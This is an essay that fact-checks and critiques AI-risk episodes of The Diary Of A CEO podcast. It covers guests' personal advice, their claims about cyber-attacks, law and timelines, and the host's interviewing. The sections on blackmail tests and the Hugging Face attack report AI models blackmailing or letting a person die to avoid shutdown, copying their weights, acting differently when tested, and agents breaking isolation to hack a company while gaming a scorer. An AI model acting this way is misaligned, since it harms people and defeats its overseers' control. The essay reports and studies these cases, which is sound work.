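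Yampolskiy also looks for investments that will pay off over a very long life, since he thinks medicine may be one breakthrough away from stopping ageing. This is consistent with his expectation that superintelligence would kill everyone, because his savings matter only if nobody builds it.

### Gawdat on children and acceptance

Gawdat, who also campaigns on happiness, suggested in his 2023 interview on The Diary Of A CEO that people without children "maybe wait a couple of years" to have them, until the future was more certain. He told parents to "go kiss them, go live". When Bartlett asked if he was serious about not having children because of AI, Gawdat said it was bigger than AI, and described a "perfect storm" that also included the economy, geopolitics and climate change.

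Gawdat's advice to wait before having children doesn't fit his own forecast. In the same interview, he expected "very unfamiliar territory" until the end of the 2040s if people didn't act. A 30-year-old who waited for that to pass would be in her mid-fifties. Anyone who waited just the two years would have reached the summer of 2025, when Gawdat returned and predicted up to fifteen years of dystopia. Delaying a child for a couple of years makes sense if the danger will soon become clearer, but he gave no reason to expect that.

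Gawdat's advice on acceptance is more carefully thought out, and he has had to follow it himself. His son, Ali, died before Gawdat became a writer. Bartlett asked whether he would bring Ali back into the world as it was in 2023. Gawdat said no, partly because Ali felt other people's pain too deeply to cope with so much of it, and partly because Ali's death had started Gawdat's work on happiness.

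Gawdat then drew on Stephen Jenkinson, a Canadian writer who spent thirty years working with dying people. Jenkinson had told him that if the world is dying, hope is the wrong starting point because it deprives people of the chance to live now. That may be wise at a deathbed, when doctors have done what they can, but AI is different, and Gawdat himself thought utopia was possible and even likely. Accepting an outcome that people could still prevent makes it a little harder to prevent.

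Bartlett said that enjoying a cup of coffee didn't go well with sounding an alarm. Gawdat asked why it had to be one or the other. He had learned from Sufism, a mystical tradition in Islam, the idea of engaging completely with the present without depending on the result. He tries to reach hundreds of thousands of people with his podcast every week, but if he lost the recording he would be upset for a minute and then work out what to do. This is a good answer to Bartlett's objection, because political campaigns can take decades and people who can't bear to lose tend to give up.

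Unlike his advice on acceptance, his advice to be a good parent to AI assumes that private behaviour can change the outcome for everyone. He says he loves the machines, believes they are already sentient and thinks people shouldn't discriminate against them. But by the end of the interview he admitted that his advice to "be a good parent and live" didn't solve the larger problem of what people would do with AI.

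### A simulation and a God

Yampolskiy is nearly certain that we are living in a computer simulation. He told Bartlett that once the technology costs about $10 a month, he will run a billion simulations of their interview. With a billion copies and one original, the odds would be a billion to one that they are in a copy. The argument depends on simulated people having experiences, which Yampolskiy called a separate philosophical question. If they don't, anyone aware of listening to the interview must be in the original.

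Yampolskiy took his advice on how to live in a simulation from the economist Robin Hanson. People should be interesting and spend time with famous people, so that whoever is running the simulation doesn't shut it down. Yampolskiy told Bartlett he was doing well, since Bartlett was rich and handsome and had famous people around him. Yampolskiy was at least half joking, but the editors teased this advice in the opening montage. Few listeners can act on it. Hanson's essay, *How to Live in a Simulation* (2001), also suggests caring less about other people and living more for today.

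Yampolskiy said that even in a simulation, pain still hurts and love is still love. When Bartlett asked how he advised his own three children, he said that everyone should live each day as if it were their last, whether they have three years left or thirty. They should do interesting and important things, help people if they can, and not spend too long on things they hate. This is good advice even if he is wrong about AI, as long as nobody takes it literally, because a person on their last day would have no reason to study for an exam or buy Bitcoin as a long-term investment.

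Bartlett said talk of simulations seemed to take some of the meaning out of people's lives. Yampolskiy replied that religious people also believe in another world that matters more than this one, and still value their lives. He thinks all religions describe the same thing, a superintelligent being who made a world, with local rules added about which animals not to eat.

The Oxford mathematician John Lennox appeared on The Diary of a CEO on 4 June 2026. In their notes to the episode, *Christian Apologist* (2026), the producers first ask whether companies are building AI "to replace God". According to Christian Today, Lennox warned that some groups already worship AI because it seems to know everything and to be everywhere. He said that transhumanists, who believe technology can take people beyond their natural limits, want to turn humans into little gods, whereas Christians believe that God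 became human.

Asked what could restore hope, Lennox said people need a basis for it that "transcends this world", and that the only one he knows is in Christ. He said his faith gives him peace and the knowledge that he is forgiven, and that people can't earn forgiveness by good works. This hope doesn't depend on what happens with AI, so even a listener who expects the worst could share it. It is of little use to someone who doesn't believe in God, and it doesn't make AI any safer. Lennox also warned that society was "sleepwalking" into a future of surveillance, and he didn't use his hope as an excuse to do nothing.

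Bartlett, who is agnostic, wrote afterwards that he hadn't felt pushed towards an answer (Houghton, 2026, *John Lennox & Steven Bartlett*). He also spoke of "one of the most compelling arguments for God" (Lewis, *Bartlett reveals ‘most compelling argument for God’*). He had noticed how peaceful Lennox and other Christian guests seemed. Their peace is some evidence that faith helps people to live with fear, but much weaker evidence that God exists.

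### Borrowing a cleverer mind

Gawdat's advice on using AI starts from how clever he thinks it is. In 2023 he put ChatGPT's IQ at 155, close to the 160 he gave Einstein, and said that a system ten times better would have an IQ of 1,600. IQ scores can't be multiplied this way because they show how far someone is from the average of 100, with every 15 points equal to one standard deviation. A score of 1,600 would be 100 standard deviations above average, which no test could measure.

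He had asked ChatGPT for fables from Sufism and Buddhism for a bedtime podcast, and now had about fifty. He said he could also give it his fifty tips on digital detox, ask for two pages on each, and edit the result into a book. He didn't want to keep competing that way, though, and compared himself to a classic car that some people would still like. But he told Bartlett to lead the AI revolution, because without people like him "the game loses morals".

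A few minutes later, Gawdat criticized the inventors of the atomic bomb for thinking that if they didn't build it, someone else would. His advice to Bartlett relies on much the same reasoning, as does the common advice to learn to use AI before your rivals do. Gawdat expected a person who uses AI well to do the work of ten who don't, which would give the first person to learn a great advantage until the others learned too.

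Bartlett's experience with voice cloning shows how quickly a helpful use of AI can become a harmful one. He had built a WhatsApp service that produced sleep meditations in famous people's voices, and he played Gawdat one that the entrepreneur Gary Vaynerchuk appeared to read but had never recorded. Bartlett had sent it to Vaynerchuk, and nobody lost money. By the time he interviewed Hinton two years later, scammers had copied Bartlett's voice and mannerisms for fake cryptocurrency adverts. He said his team had spent weeks asking Meta to remove them, while people who had lost money wrote to him.

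### The call to protest

The title of Harris's episode ends with "We Need To Start Protesting!", but the call to protest probably came from Bartlett. The Singju Post's transcript sometimes mixes up the speakers, but "I think we need to protest" directly follows a question, clearly from Bartlett, about what he and a colleague should do. Harris agreed that it would "come to that".

Harris's own requests were more specific. He asked listeners to vote only for politicians who treat AI as a top issue, and to demand an agreement between the major powers, compulsory testing and safety rules for AI companions. He said the first step was to send the video to the ten most powerful people they knew, and for each of them to send it to ten more. He believes people would choose differently if "everybody knows that everybody else knows". This is the best part of his case. Many people may worry about AI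 but say nothing because they think they are alone, and will act only when they see that others are worried too.

Bartlett offered prizes, including caps and diaries, for sharing the episode. These may have spread the video faster, but they weakened the signal Harris wanted to send, because people who receive the link can't tell whether the sender is afraid for humanity or wants a prize.

Asked what the average person should do, Hinton said "there's not much they can do" except press governments to make the big companies work on safety. He compared AI with climate change, where he said progress depends on whether politicians can control the energy companies' lobbyists, not on whether people sort their plastic bags.

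Yampolskiy also said "not much", and compared listeners' influence on AI with their influence on a nuclear war. He said those who wanted to help could join Pause AI or Stop AI, two protest groups. He supports anything peaceful and legal, and thinks protests would have an effect if most of the population took part. He doubts that a law would be enough, because fining a company would be useless once it had destroyed humanity. He would rather persuade the people building superintelligence that it will be bad for them personally.

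In 2023 Gawdat said people should "walk the streets" and governments should tax AI businesses at 98%, partly to support those who lose their jobs. Later in the interview he put the rate at 70 or 80%. Bartlett said he would move his company to Dubai, and Gawdat conceded the point, saying he had never claimed that we have an answer.

Joining a protest movement can be worth a few afternoons even though, as Hinton and Yampolskiy rightly say, no single listener will decide what happens. If ten million people joined a movement that lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point, they would save an expected 80 million of the eight billion people alive, or eight lives per member. Nobody knows whether a movement could achieve this, and many of its members might make no difference.

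In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Anyone could sign, and Hinton, Russell and Bengio did. Four months earlier, Hinton had told Bartlett that he didn't believe anyone would slow AI down. That doesn't conflict with supporting a ban, but on Bartlett's show he had told the public only to ask for safety research.

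### Private answers to a shared problem

Hinton's remark about plastic bags is a short version of an old criticism of self-help. In *Individualization* (2001), the political scientist Michael Maniates argued that people who see environmental damage as a matter of their own shopping and recycling stop thinking about institutions and political power. The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein extended the argument to many other problems in *The i-Frame and the s-Frame* (2022), and pointed out that companies like to shift attention to individuals. The oil company BP, for example, helped popularize the idea of a personal carbon footprint.

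None of these works is about AI podcasts, but their criticism fits a show that follows a warning about human extinction with tips on where to put one's money. Opening three bank accounts, staying calm and learning to use ChatGPT might each improve a listener's life, but they leave AI companies free to carry on as before.

Bartlett replied that people won't change their priorities until something feels like an emergency in their own lives. He told Gawdat about an anonymous poll in which he had asked people whether they would take £1,000 if doing so released as much carbon as all the world's private jets do in a year. Most said they would.

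The poll was small, but few people would doubt that personal worries get more attention than global ones. Someone who fears for her savings will listen to the episode out of self-interest, then open another bank account to protect them. Joining the imaginary movement of ten million would lower her own chance of dying by only about one in a billion. Yampolskiy's appeal to self-interest works better on the head of an AI company, whose decisions could greatly change his own chance of survival.

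Experiments on climate policy suggest that small remedies can even reduce support for large ones. In *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein found that people were less likely to support a carbon tax if they could also choose a gentler measure, which enrolled households in green energy unless they opted out. The effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little the gentler measure would achieve. If AI works the same way, podcasts can give personal advice without weakening support for political action, provided they are honest about how little the advice will achieve. Hinton came closest to this when he told Bartlett about his three banks and later said that ordinary people could do little except press their governments.

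## How accurate are the guests' facts and dates?

Nobody can check some of the guests' most alarming claims, because they concern machines that don't exist yet. Others can be checked because they concern a law, an experiment or a date, and the table below covers twelve of these that were central to their episodes. It credits the producers for any claim that comes from an episode's title or description and not from the guest.

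| Who | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Cyber-attacks rose by 1,200% between 2023 and 2024 | Wrong |
| Hinton | People of modest skill can now make new viruses cheaply with AI | Unsupported |
| Hinton | European AI rules don't apply to military uses | Right |
| Hinton | The law requires companies to maximise profits | Wrong |
| Harris | AI models blackmail people and copy themselves | Right but stripped of conditions |
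| Russell | The head of Anthropic puts the risk of extinction at up to 25% | Right number, wrong event |
| Russell | AGI would be worth $15 quadrillion | Right but stripped of conditions |
| Gawdat, 2023 | AI would redefine the world by 2025 or 2026 | Partly right, but vague |
| Gawdat's producers, 2026 | AGI has already arrived | Wrong on his 2025 definition |
| Yampolskiy | AGI may arrive by 2027 | Too early to say |
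| Producers, for Harris and Bengio | Everything changes in two years | Too early to say |
| Hinton | All the short-term risks come from misuse | Wrong |

### Hinton's list of dangers

Hinton said on The Diary Of A CEO that cyber-attacks had increased "by about a factor of 12, 1,200%" between 2023 and 2024. He thought language models were probably the cause, since they make phishing easier. Phishing messages trick people into giving away passwords or money. He then talked about keeping his savings in three banks.

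Hinton didn't name a source. The closest match is *The State of Phishing* (2023), a report by the email security company SlashNext, which reported 1,265% more malicious phishing emails than in the last quarter of 2022. If Hinton's number came from this report, it covers one type of attack in a different year, based on data from one company that sells protection against it. The arithmetic is also slightly off, since a twelvefold increase is a rise of 1,100%.

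Broader counts show nothing close to a twelvefold rise in attacks. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 880,000 complaints in 2023 and 860,000 in 2024, although reported losses rose by a third, to $16.6 billion. Many victims never contact the FBI, so attacks may well have increased, but an increase that large would very likely have shown up in the complaints.

Hinton's explanation is better supported than his number. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Fredrik Heiding and colleagues sent test emails to 101 people. About 54% clicked the link in personalized messages written by AI, the same rate as for messages written by human experts. The rate for ordinary junk mail was 12%.

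His 2030 date for AI inventing its own cyber-attacks now looks cautious. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, which its safety rules define partly by whether a model can devise and carry out new strategies against well-defended targets. OpenAI made the rating itself, but it has little reason to exaggerate a danger that obliges it to restrict its own product.

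Hinton told Bartlett, "You can now create new viruses relatively cheaply using AI," and said it didn't take a very skilled molecular biologist. He imagined a man with a grudge doing this, or a small cult that could raise a few million dollars. He was less worried about governments, because they would fear retaliation and the virus might spread to their own people.

Eight months later, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues published the best available test, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups and gave them eight weeks to work on tasks that modeled part of the process of producing a virus. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

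So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and the researchers' best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though their range included no benefit. The trial also used models available in mid-2025, and those of autumn 2026 are far more capable. But Hinton was talking about what people could do "now", in June 2025, and the trial ran that summer.

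The cult in Hinton's warning has a real precedent in Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese sect with trained scientists among its members. It tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and failed, then killed people with nerve gas instead. Aum's scientific knowledge wasn't enough, and most of the novices in the trial also struggled with practical work. Hinton's claim about AI designing viruses has better support. In September 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues reported that AI had designed complete genomes for new viruses that infect bacteria, and that sixteen of them worked. But these researchers were specialists in a well-equipped laboratory, unlike the man with a grudge in Hinton's warning.

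Hinton was right that European AI rules exempt military uses. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act (2024) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, partly because the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. Systems that also have civilian uses are still covered. But he went too far in concluding that governments are "not willing to regulate themselves", because the same law limits how the police can use facial recognition in public places and bans governments as well as companies from scoring people on their social behaviour.

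### Do companies have to chase profit?

Hinton told Bartlett that big companies are "legally required to try and maximize profits", and later repeated that they are "legally obliged" to do so. Bartlett concluded, "So we almost can't blame the company, can we?"

American law, which covers the leading Western AI companies, doesn't go that far. Directors have to be loyal to the company and its shareholders, but courts rarely second-guess an honest business decision, even one that costs money. In Burwell v. Hobby Lobby (2014), the Supreme Court wrote that modern corporate law doesn't require companies to pursue profit at the expense of everything else. But there are limits. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled against the directors of the classified-adverts site Craigslist, who had openly put the site's community ahead of its shareholders' financial interests while trying to keep eBay from gaining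 influence.

The claim is especially inaccurate for OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' interests against a public purpose written into its charter. When Hinton spoke, a non-profit controlled OpenAI's business, and the company's terms for investors put its mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation four months later, with the non-profit still in control. These arrangements are weaker than they sound, because only shareholders can sue to make a public benefit corporation's directors respect its public purpose. But the law would support a director of either company who chose safety over profit.

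Russell gives a better version of Hinton's argument. According to *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026), he believes every head of a leading AI company "wants to disarm" but can't do it alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove him. Gawdat described the same trap in 2023. He said on The Diary Of A CEO that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had answered calls for a pause by saying he couldn't stop because Google would suffer if others carried on.

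This pressure comes from competition, not law, and it affects some executives less than others. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so investors can't remove him. Sam Altman kept his job when OpenAI suspended some of its training for two weeks in August 2026. But that was a brief, partial pause, and Russell may be right about anyone who tried to stop for good.

If the law obliged companies to put profit first, listeners should ask for a change to company law. If competition is the trouble, they should ask for a safety rule that binds every company equally, which Hinton went on to recommend.

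### The blackmail tests

Harris's argument about China depends heavily on laboratory tests, which he offered as proof that today's AI is already uncontrollable. On The Diary Of A CEO he described a model that reads in a company's emails that it is about to be replaced and that an executive is having an affair, then blackmails the executive. He said that leading models did this "between 79 and 96% of the time".

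The figures come from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). The researchers gave each model a goal and control of an imaginary company's email account. The model then came across messages revealing that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. The researchers ran the scenario many times with each model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and a Google model threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, models from OpenAI and xAI in 80%, and DeepSeek's in 79%.

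Harris remembered the range of blackmail rates correctly, though he thought that xAI's model might have reached 96%, which was Google's score. He also told Bartlett that the company was fictional, which was the most important condition of the test. But he said that "all of them" behave this way, when some of the sixteen models Anthropic tested did so far less often. Two OpenAI models misunderstood the scenario, and after the researchers adapted it for them, the rates were 9% and 1%.

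He left out that the researchers wrote the emails so that blackmail was almost the only way for the model to protect itself and its goal. They did this to find out whether a model would ever resort to blackmail, which a test with an easy alternative might not have shown. The 96% figure is therefore not the chance that an office assistant will blackmail its user. Anthropic reported that it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

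Anthropic tested whether the models were only playing a part in an obviously staged scenario by checking what Claude Opus 4 wrote while deciding. It blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, compared with 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was probably in a test. A model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to why it acts, but the result counts against the idea that only play-acting produced the blackmail.

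According to esguniversity, Russell also said that AI systems in a test had chosen to preserve themselves even if it meant allowing a person to die. Anthropic ran a scenario like this in the same study. The executive was trapped in an overheating server room, and the model could cancel the emergency call. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs. The researchers called the set-up extremely contrived.

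Harris also said that if you tell a model you are going to replace it, "it will copy its own code and try to preserve itself on another computer". This resembles an experiment in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024) by Apollo Research, a British group that tests AI for deception. The researchers told models to pursue a goal at all costs, then let them find a note saying they would be replaced by a model with a different goal, along with a file that appeared to contain their own weights. OpenAI's o1 tried to copy the file in about 2% of runs, so Harris's "will" is too strong. No model escaped, because the file was a dummy.

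These tests support a narrower claim than Harris's, that a model can work out a harmful plan nobody suggested to it and sometimes choose it. They don't show whether training can remove this behavior. Two months before Harris's interview, Anthropic reported that its newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in these scenarios. But the new model was also better at noticing tests, so it may have learned to behave well only when it thinks it is being tested.

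Harris's facts about what AI can do were mostly accurate. He said that models had found 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software over the summer, which matches a result from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. He also said that Claude 4.5 could do "30 hours of uncomplicated programming tasks at the high end". That was Anthropic's own claim about how long the model could keep working, and it doesn't mean the model can reliably complete tasks that would take a person 30 hours. METR, an independent group that measures how well AI systems work alone, estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person roughly two hours.

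### Russell's numbers

On The Diary Of A CEO, Russell said that Anthropic's Dario Amodei "estimates up to a 25% risk of extinction". Amodei did give a 25% figure, at an Axios conference in September 2025, but for the chance that things go "really, really badly". That may include extinction, but it would also include an AI-run dictatorship or a devastating war. The producers made the same change to Kokotajlo's 70%, presenting a broader risk as a risk of extinction.

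The 30% at the top of Russell's supposed range seems to be Elon Musk's. A summary published with the transcript on the website StationLM attributes it to him. But Musk has usually said 10 to 20%, and a week earlier on the same show, Harris had said that Musk gave 20% in an interview with Joe Rogan.

Russell's comparison with Russian roulette is fair if the estimates are accurate. A revolver with one bullet in six chambers kills 17% of the time, which is less than the estimates of 20% and 25% but more than Hinton's lower figure of 10%. Bove reports that Russell used the comparison again in New Delhi in February 2026, when he called it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies play Russian roulette with everyone on earth.

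He also said that the heads of the leading companies "all signed" a statement about extinction in May 2023. Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, but Musk, Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia did not. The statement called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but didn't estimate how likely extinction is.

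Russell seems to know that the executives' percentages involve little calculation. According to an automated summary of his interview on The Diary Of A CEO, he called their 25% guesswork and contrasted it with nuclear engineers' analysis. He would require proof that the chance of extinction is below one in 100 million per year. If the executives' 25% were spread evenly over 25 years, the yearly risk would be a little over 1%, more than a million times his limit. The arithmetic is correct, but the 25% is a guess and no regulator has adopted his limit.

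Russell appears to have worked out the $15 quadrillion figure himself. In *Human Compatible* he supposed that AGI could give everyone in the world the living standard of a comfortable Westerner, which would raise world output about tenfold, from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. Economists convert a permanent yearly gain into a present value by dividing it by a discount rate, which reflects how much less people value money they will get later. At a rate of 5%, the gain of $674 trillion a year is worth about $13.5 quadrillion, and later growth in the world economy would account for the rise to $15 quadrillion.

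The estimate would fall by half at a discount rate of 10%, and by more than 60% if the new living standard took twenty years to arrive. It also measures what AGI would be worth to humanity. AGI's owners would receive less, because a company that could do everyone's work would still need customers with money, and competitors would push its prices down. The number is reasonable as an illustration of why investors are excited, but far too big as an estimate of what companies could earn from AGI.

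Russell overstated another large sum. He said that the budget for AGI would reach a trillion dollars in 2026, 50 times the cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Bove reports that analysts expected American companies to invest more than $600 billion in AI this year. Much of that pays for data centres that run existing products. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or roughly $35 billion in today's money, not the $20 billion that Russell gave. The AI spending is therefore about 17 times the project's cost, which is still enormous, so Russell's point holds.

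One of Russell's most memorable claims can't be checked. He said the head of a leading AI company had told him the best hope was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because only that would make governments regulate. Bartlett asked whether it would take a nuclear disaster. Russell said no, and suggested that someone might use AI to engineer a pandemic or that an AI system might crash the financial system. In the episode description, the producers of The Diary Of A CEO promised to explain why "only a nuclear-level AI catastrophe will wake us up". Russell didn't name the executive, and neither Harris nor Bartlett named the people in their own stories about private conversations. These stories do much to persuade listeners that insiders are secretly terrified, but nobody outside the conversations can check them.

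### Two years, five years or already here

In June 2023, Gawdat said that AI would redefine the world "within the next few years", and added, "We're not talking 2040. We're talking 2025, 2026." Three years later, AI is one of the largest investments in history and a subject of talks between presidents. Yet nearly four in five American businesses told the Census Bureau this year that they weren't using it. Gawdat was right that the change would come soon, but "redefine" is too vague to check.

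His more specific predictions were wrong. He expected each new version of ChatGPT to be ten times smarter than the last, and thought this could bring an IQ of 1,600 within "a few months". GPT-5 came out 26 months after the interview. It was much better than GPT-4 at many things but still made mistakes that a child would catch.

METR has a better way of measuring progress. It times skilled people on a large set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI system and finds the task length, in human working time, at which the system succeeds half the time. For GPT-4, the best model when Gawdat first gave his warning, that length was about three and a half minutes. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-5's at three and a half hours. By spring 2026, the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers measurements with its current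 tasks unreliable. On these figures, the length doubled every four or five months for three years.

If AI keeps improving at software tasks at the same rate, a model at the end of 2027 would have a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person nine or ten working weeks. This trend is the best evidence for the guests' short timelines, but it doesn't show that AI could do a nurse's job, or that anyone would trust a system that fails half the time. Software is also unusually easy for AI to learn, because a computer can check whether a program works.

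Yampolskiy expects AGI as soon as 2027, a year that ends in nearly fifteen months. His date is earlier than most current forecasts. In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. The test for the later date is stricter and includes directing a robot to assemble a complicated model car, so the four-year gap is partly due to how long forecasters think robots will need.

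Other forecasters give much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical job. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, assuming it happens this century. Based on recent benchmark results, the institute thinks its experts are seriously underestimating progress. A reader can reasonably conclude that Yampolskiy's date is early but possible, and that he should have given a range.

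Harris told Bartlett that most people in the industry believe AGI will come "between the next two and ten years at the latest", though he wasn't sure that current methods would get there. The producers titled the episode "We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes", using only the shortest time he mentioned. They used the same phrase in the title of Bengio's episode three weeks later, so it is probably theirs. In 2023, Bengio had written that he expected superhuman AI in five to twenty years, with 95% confidence, or between 2028 and 2043.

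Russell's view was changed in a similar way. Bartlett read him a list of dates from the heads of AI companies and remarked that they were all predicting AGI within about five years, although Hassabis's answer on the list was 2030 to 2035. "I actually think it'll take longer," Russell replied. He said companies may already have a thousand times more computing power than AGI requires, but don't understand how to build it. The episode's title still presented 2030 as a possible "point of no return", and the producers promised to explain how AGI "could replace humans by 2030". Russell's disagreement with the executives comes up only about a quarter of an hour into the interview.

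By June 2026 the producers of The Diary Of A CEO were presenting Gawdat as someone who would reveal "why AGI has already arrived". This was wrong by the definition he had given Fortune a year earlier, a machine better than most humans at everything. Robots couldn't do most physical work, and software still failed at puzzles that people find easy. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of small, unfamiliar games whose rules players must work out for themselves. People can solve all of them, but the best AI system at the time scored 0.5%.

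But the gap closed quickly. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July and GPT-6 Astra almost 63% in September. Astra scored 99.9% when it could use OpenAI's memory-management features. The foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. Gawdat's prediction may turn out to be only a few years early. By a looser definition of AGI, such as an AI that can hold an intelligent conversation on any subject, the date he gave was too late.

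Harris's prediction about how AI would speed up its own development has held up best. He said that companies were racing to automate AI research, and that AI wrote 70 to 90% of the code at the leading laboratories. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code it added in May. In September the company said that Claude now "leads" 26% of its research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic's own models made its ratings. Writing most of the code also doesn't mean that AI chooses what to build. But Harris was right about the goal, which the companies now state openly.

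Kokotajlo, whose episode came out in July 2026, is easier to hold to account than the other guests. The producers of The Diary Of A CEO wrote that superintelligence could arrive "before the end of the decade", meaning by the end of 2029 or 2030. His organisation, the AI Futures Project, also publishes updates to its forecasts, so anyone can see when he changes his mind. None of the other guests with short timelines does this regularly.

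### The attack on Hugging Face

Harris's examples came from fictional companies, and sceptics could point this out until a real company was attacked in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI discovered that the attackers were probably its own AI agents, which it had been testing for hacking ability. OpenAI describes the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July, in the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

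METR published its own investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents took part in the test and were supposed to work in isolation. Instead, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying more to understand how the test's scoring worked than to steal the answers.

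This fits Russell's argument about goals better than it fits the blackmail tests. The agents had a score to improve, and learning how the scorer worked was a way to do that, whatever the test's designers intended. METR's account gives no sign that the agents were trying to survive. They also didn't turn on an employer in an ordinary office, as the AI in Harris's blackmail example did, but hacked the wrong target after OpenAI had asked them to hack.

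The attack also counts against Yampolskiy's assumption that the first serious failure would be the last. People discovered the attack, contained the agents and published reports that others can learn from, and OpenAI's pause followed in August. But OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to work out that its own agents were probably responsible, and the victim had gone public by then. Agents trying to hide might have gone unidentified for longer.

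Despite the alarming title of his 2025 interview, Hinton underestimated the danger of AI agents attacking without instructions. He attributed all the short-term risks to people misusing AI, but thirteen months after the episode came out, hundreds of agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack.

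## Does the host test what guests say?

When Hinton wrongly said that cyber-attacks had risen by 1,200% in a year, Bartlett didn't ask where the figure came from. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he asked for an explanation of phishing, "for anyone that doesn't know". A few minutes later he backed up Hinton's claim, calling cyber-attacks a very real threat and saying there had been "an explosion" of them.

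### How Bartlett asks questions

Most of Bartlett's questions help listeners follow the conversation. He offered to write down Hinton's list of dangers so they could go through it, and he asked what "indignant" meant. That suits an audience new to the subject, but an interviewer focused on getting an idea explained tends to accept it without testing it. When Hinton said that people without much skill could now make new viruses with AI, Bartlett moved straight on to what a hostile government might do.

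Bartlett asked Hinton his best question after Hinton admitted that he was slow to see that machines might overtake people. He asked bluntly, "How could you not have foreseen that?" Hinton called it a very good question and blamed the weakness of early neural networks. Hinton, one of the field's leading scientists, had misjudged it for decades. Bartlett could have asked why anyone should trust his judgement about the next twenty years, but he asked when Hinton had changed his mind.

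When Bartlett disagrees, he usually offers a comparison. He raised the atomic bomb and affectionate lions with Hinton, and global warming with Gawdat and Harris. These are often good objections because they test whether an argument holds together, but they don't test facts, and Bartlett doesn't always insist on an answer. Hinton never quite answered the point about the bomb before the conversation moved on to European regulation. Listeners who thought of AI as another scare like the bomb could have finished the episode still thinking so, which also hurt Hinton's cause.

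Bartlett also adds claims of his own. The most dramatic are second-hand stories about what the heads of AI companies say in private, but he makes smaller ones too. He told Hinton that OpenAI can't release new products in Europe because of the rules there. Usually the rules only delay a release. OpenAI's video generator Sora, for example, reached the European Union less than three months after its American launch. Bartlett also mentioned "lots of talk" about Covid and the Wuhan laboratory while asking whether a government could pay scientists to make a virus. Hinton answered the question about governments and neither man returned to Wuhan, so listeners weren't told that scientists still disagree about whether Covid came from the laboratory.

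The most serious claim Bartlett left unchallenged was about Elon Musk, whose team was then collecting data from American government departments. Hinton said this was exactly what someone would do to corrupt an election, and that he wouldn't be surprised if it was part of the motive. He admitted he had "no reason other than common sense" to think so, and mentioned the official explanation, efficiency. Bartlett asked how the data would help but didn't ask for evidence.

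### What the BBC counted

The BBC World Service has checked the show's health episodes far more thoroughly than anyone seems to have checked its AI episodes. For *Steven Bartlett sharing harmful health misinformation in Diary of CEO podcast*, published in December 2024, its journalists reviewed the 23 health episodes released between April and November that year. They found potentially harmful claims in 15 and checked those 15 with four experts: David Grimes, who researches cancer; Heidi Larson, who studies public confidence in healthcare; Partha Kar, a diabetes adviser to the National Health Service; and the surgeon Liz O'Riordan.

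Accounts of the investigation cite either 23 or 15 episodes because the BBC used both numbers. Its average of 14 harmful claims per episode applies only to the 15, for a total of about 210. If the other eight contained none, the average for all 23 would be about nine. The BBC counted a claim as harmful if following it as advice could damage someone's health.

In October 2024 the cancer researcher Thomas Seyfried told Bartlett that radiotherapy and chemotherapy add only a month or two to patients' lives, and compared modern treatment to "medieval cures". Bartlett didn't react. Cancer survival in the UK has doubled in fifty years. In July the doctor Aseem Malhotra said the Covid vaccine had done society more harm than good. Bartlett defended the interview at the end of the episode, saying he wanted to present "some of the other side" because "the truth is usually somewhere in the middle".

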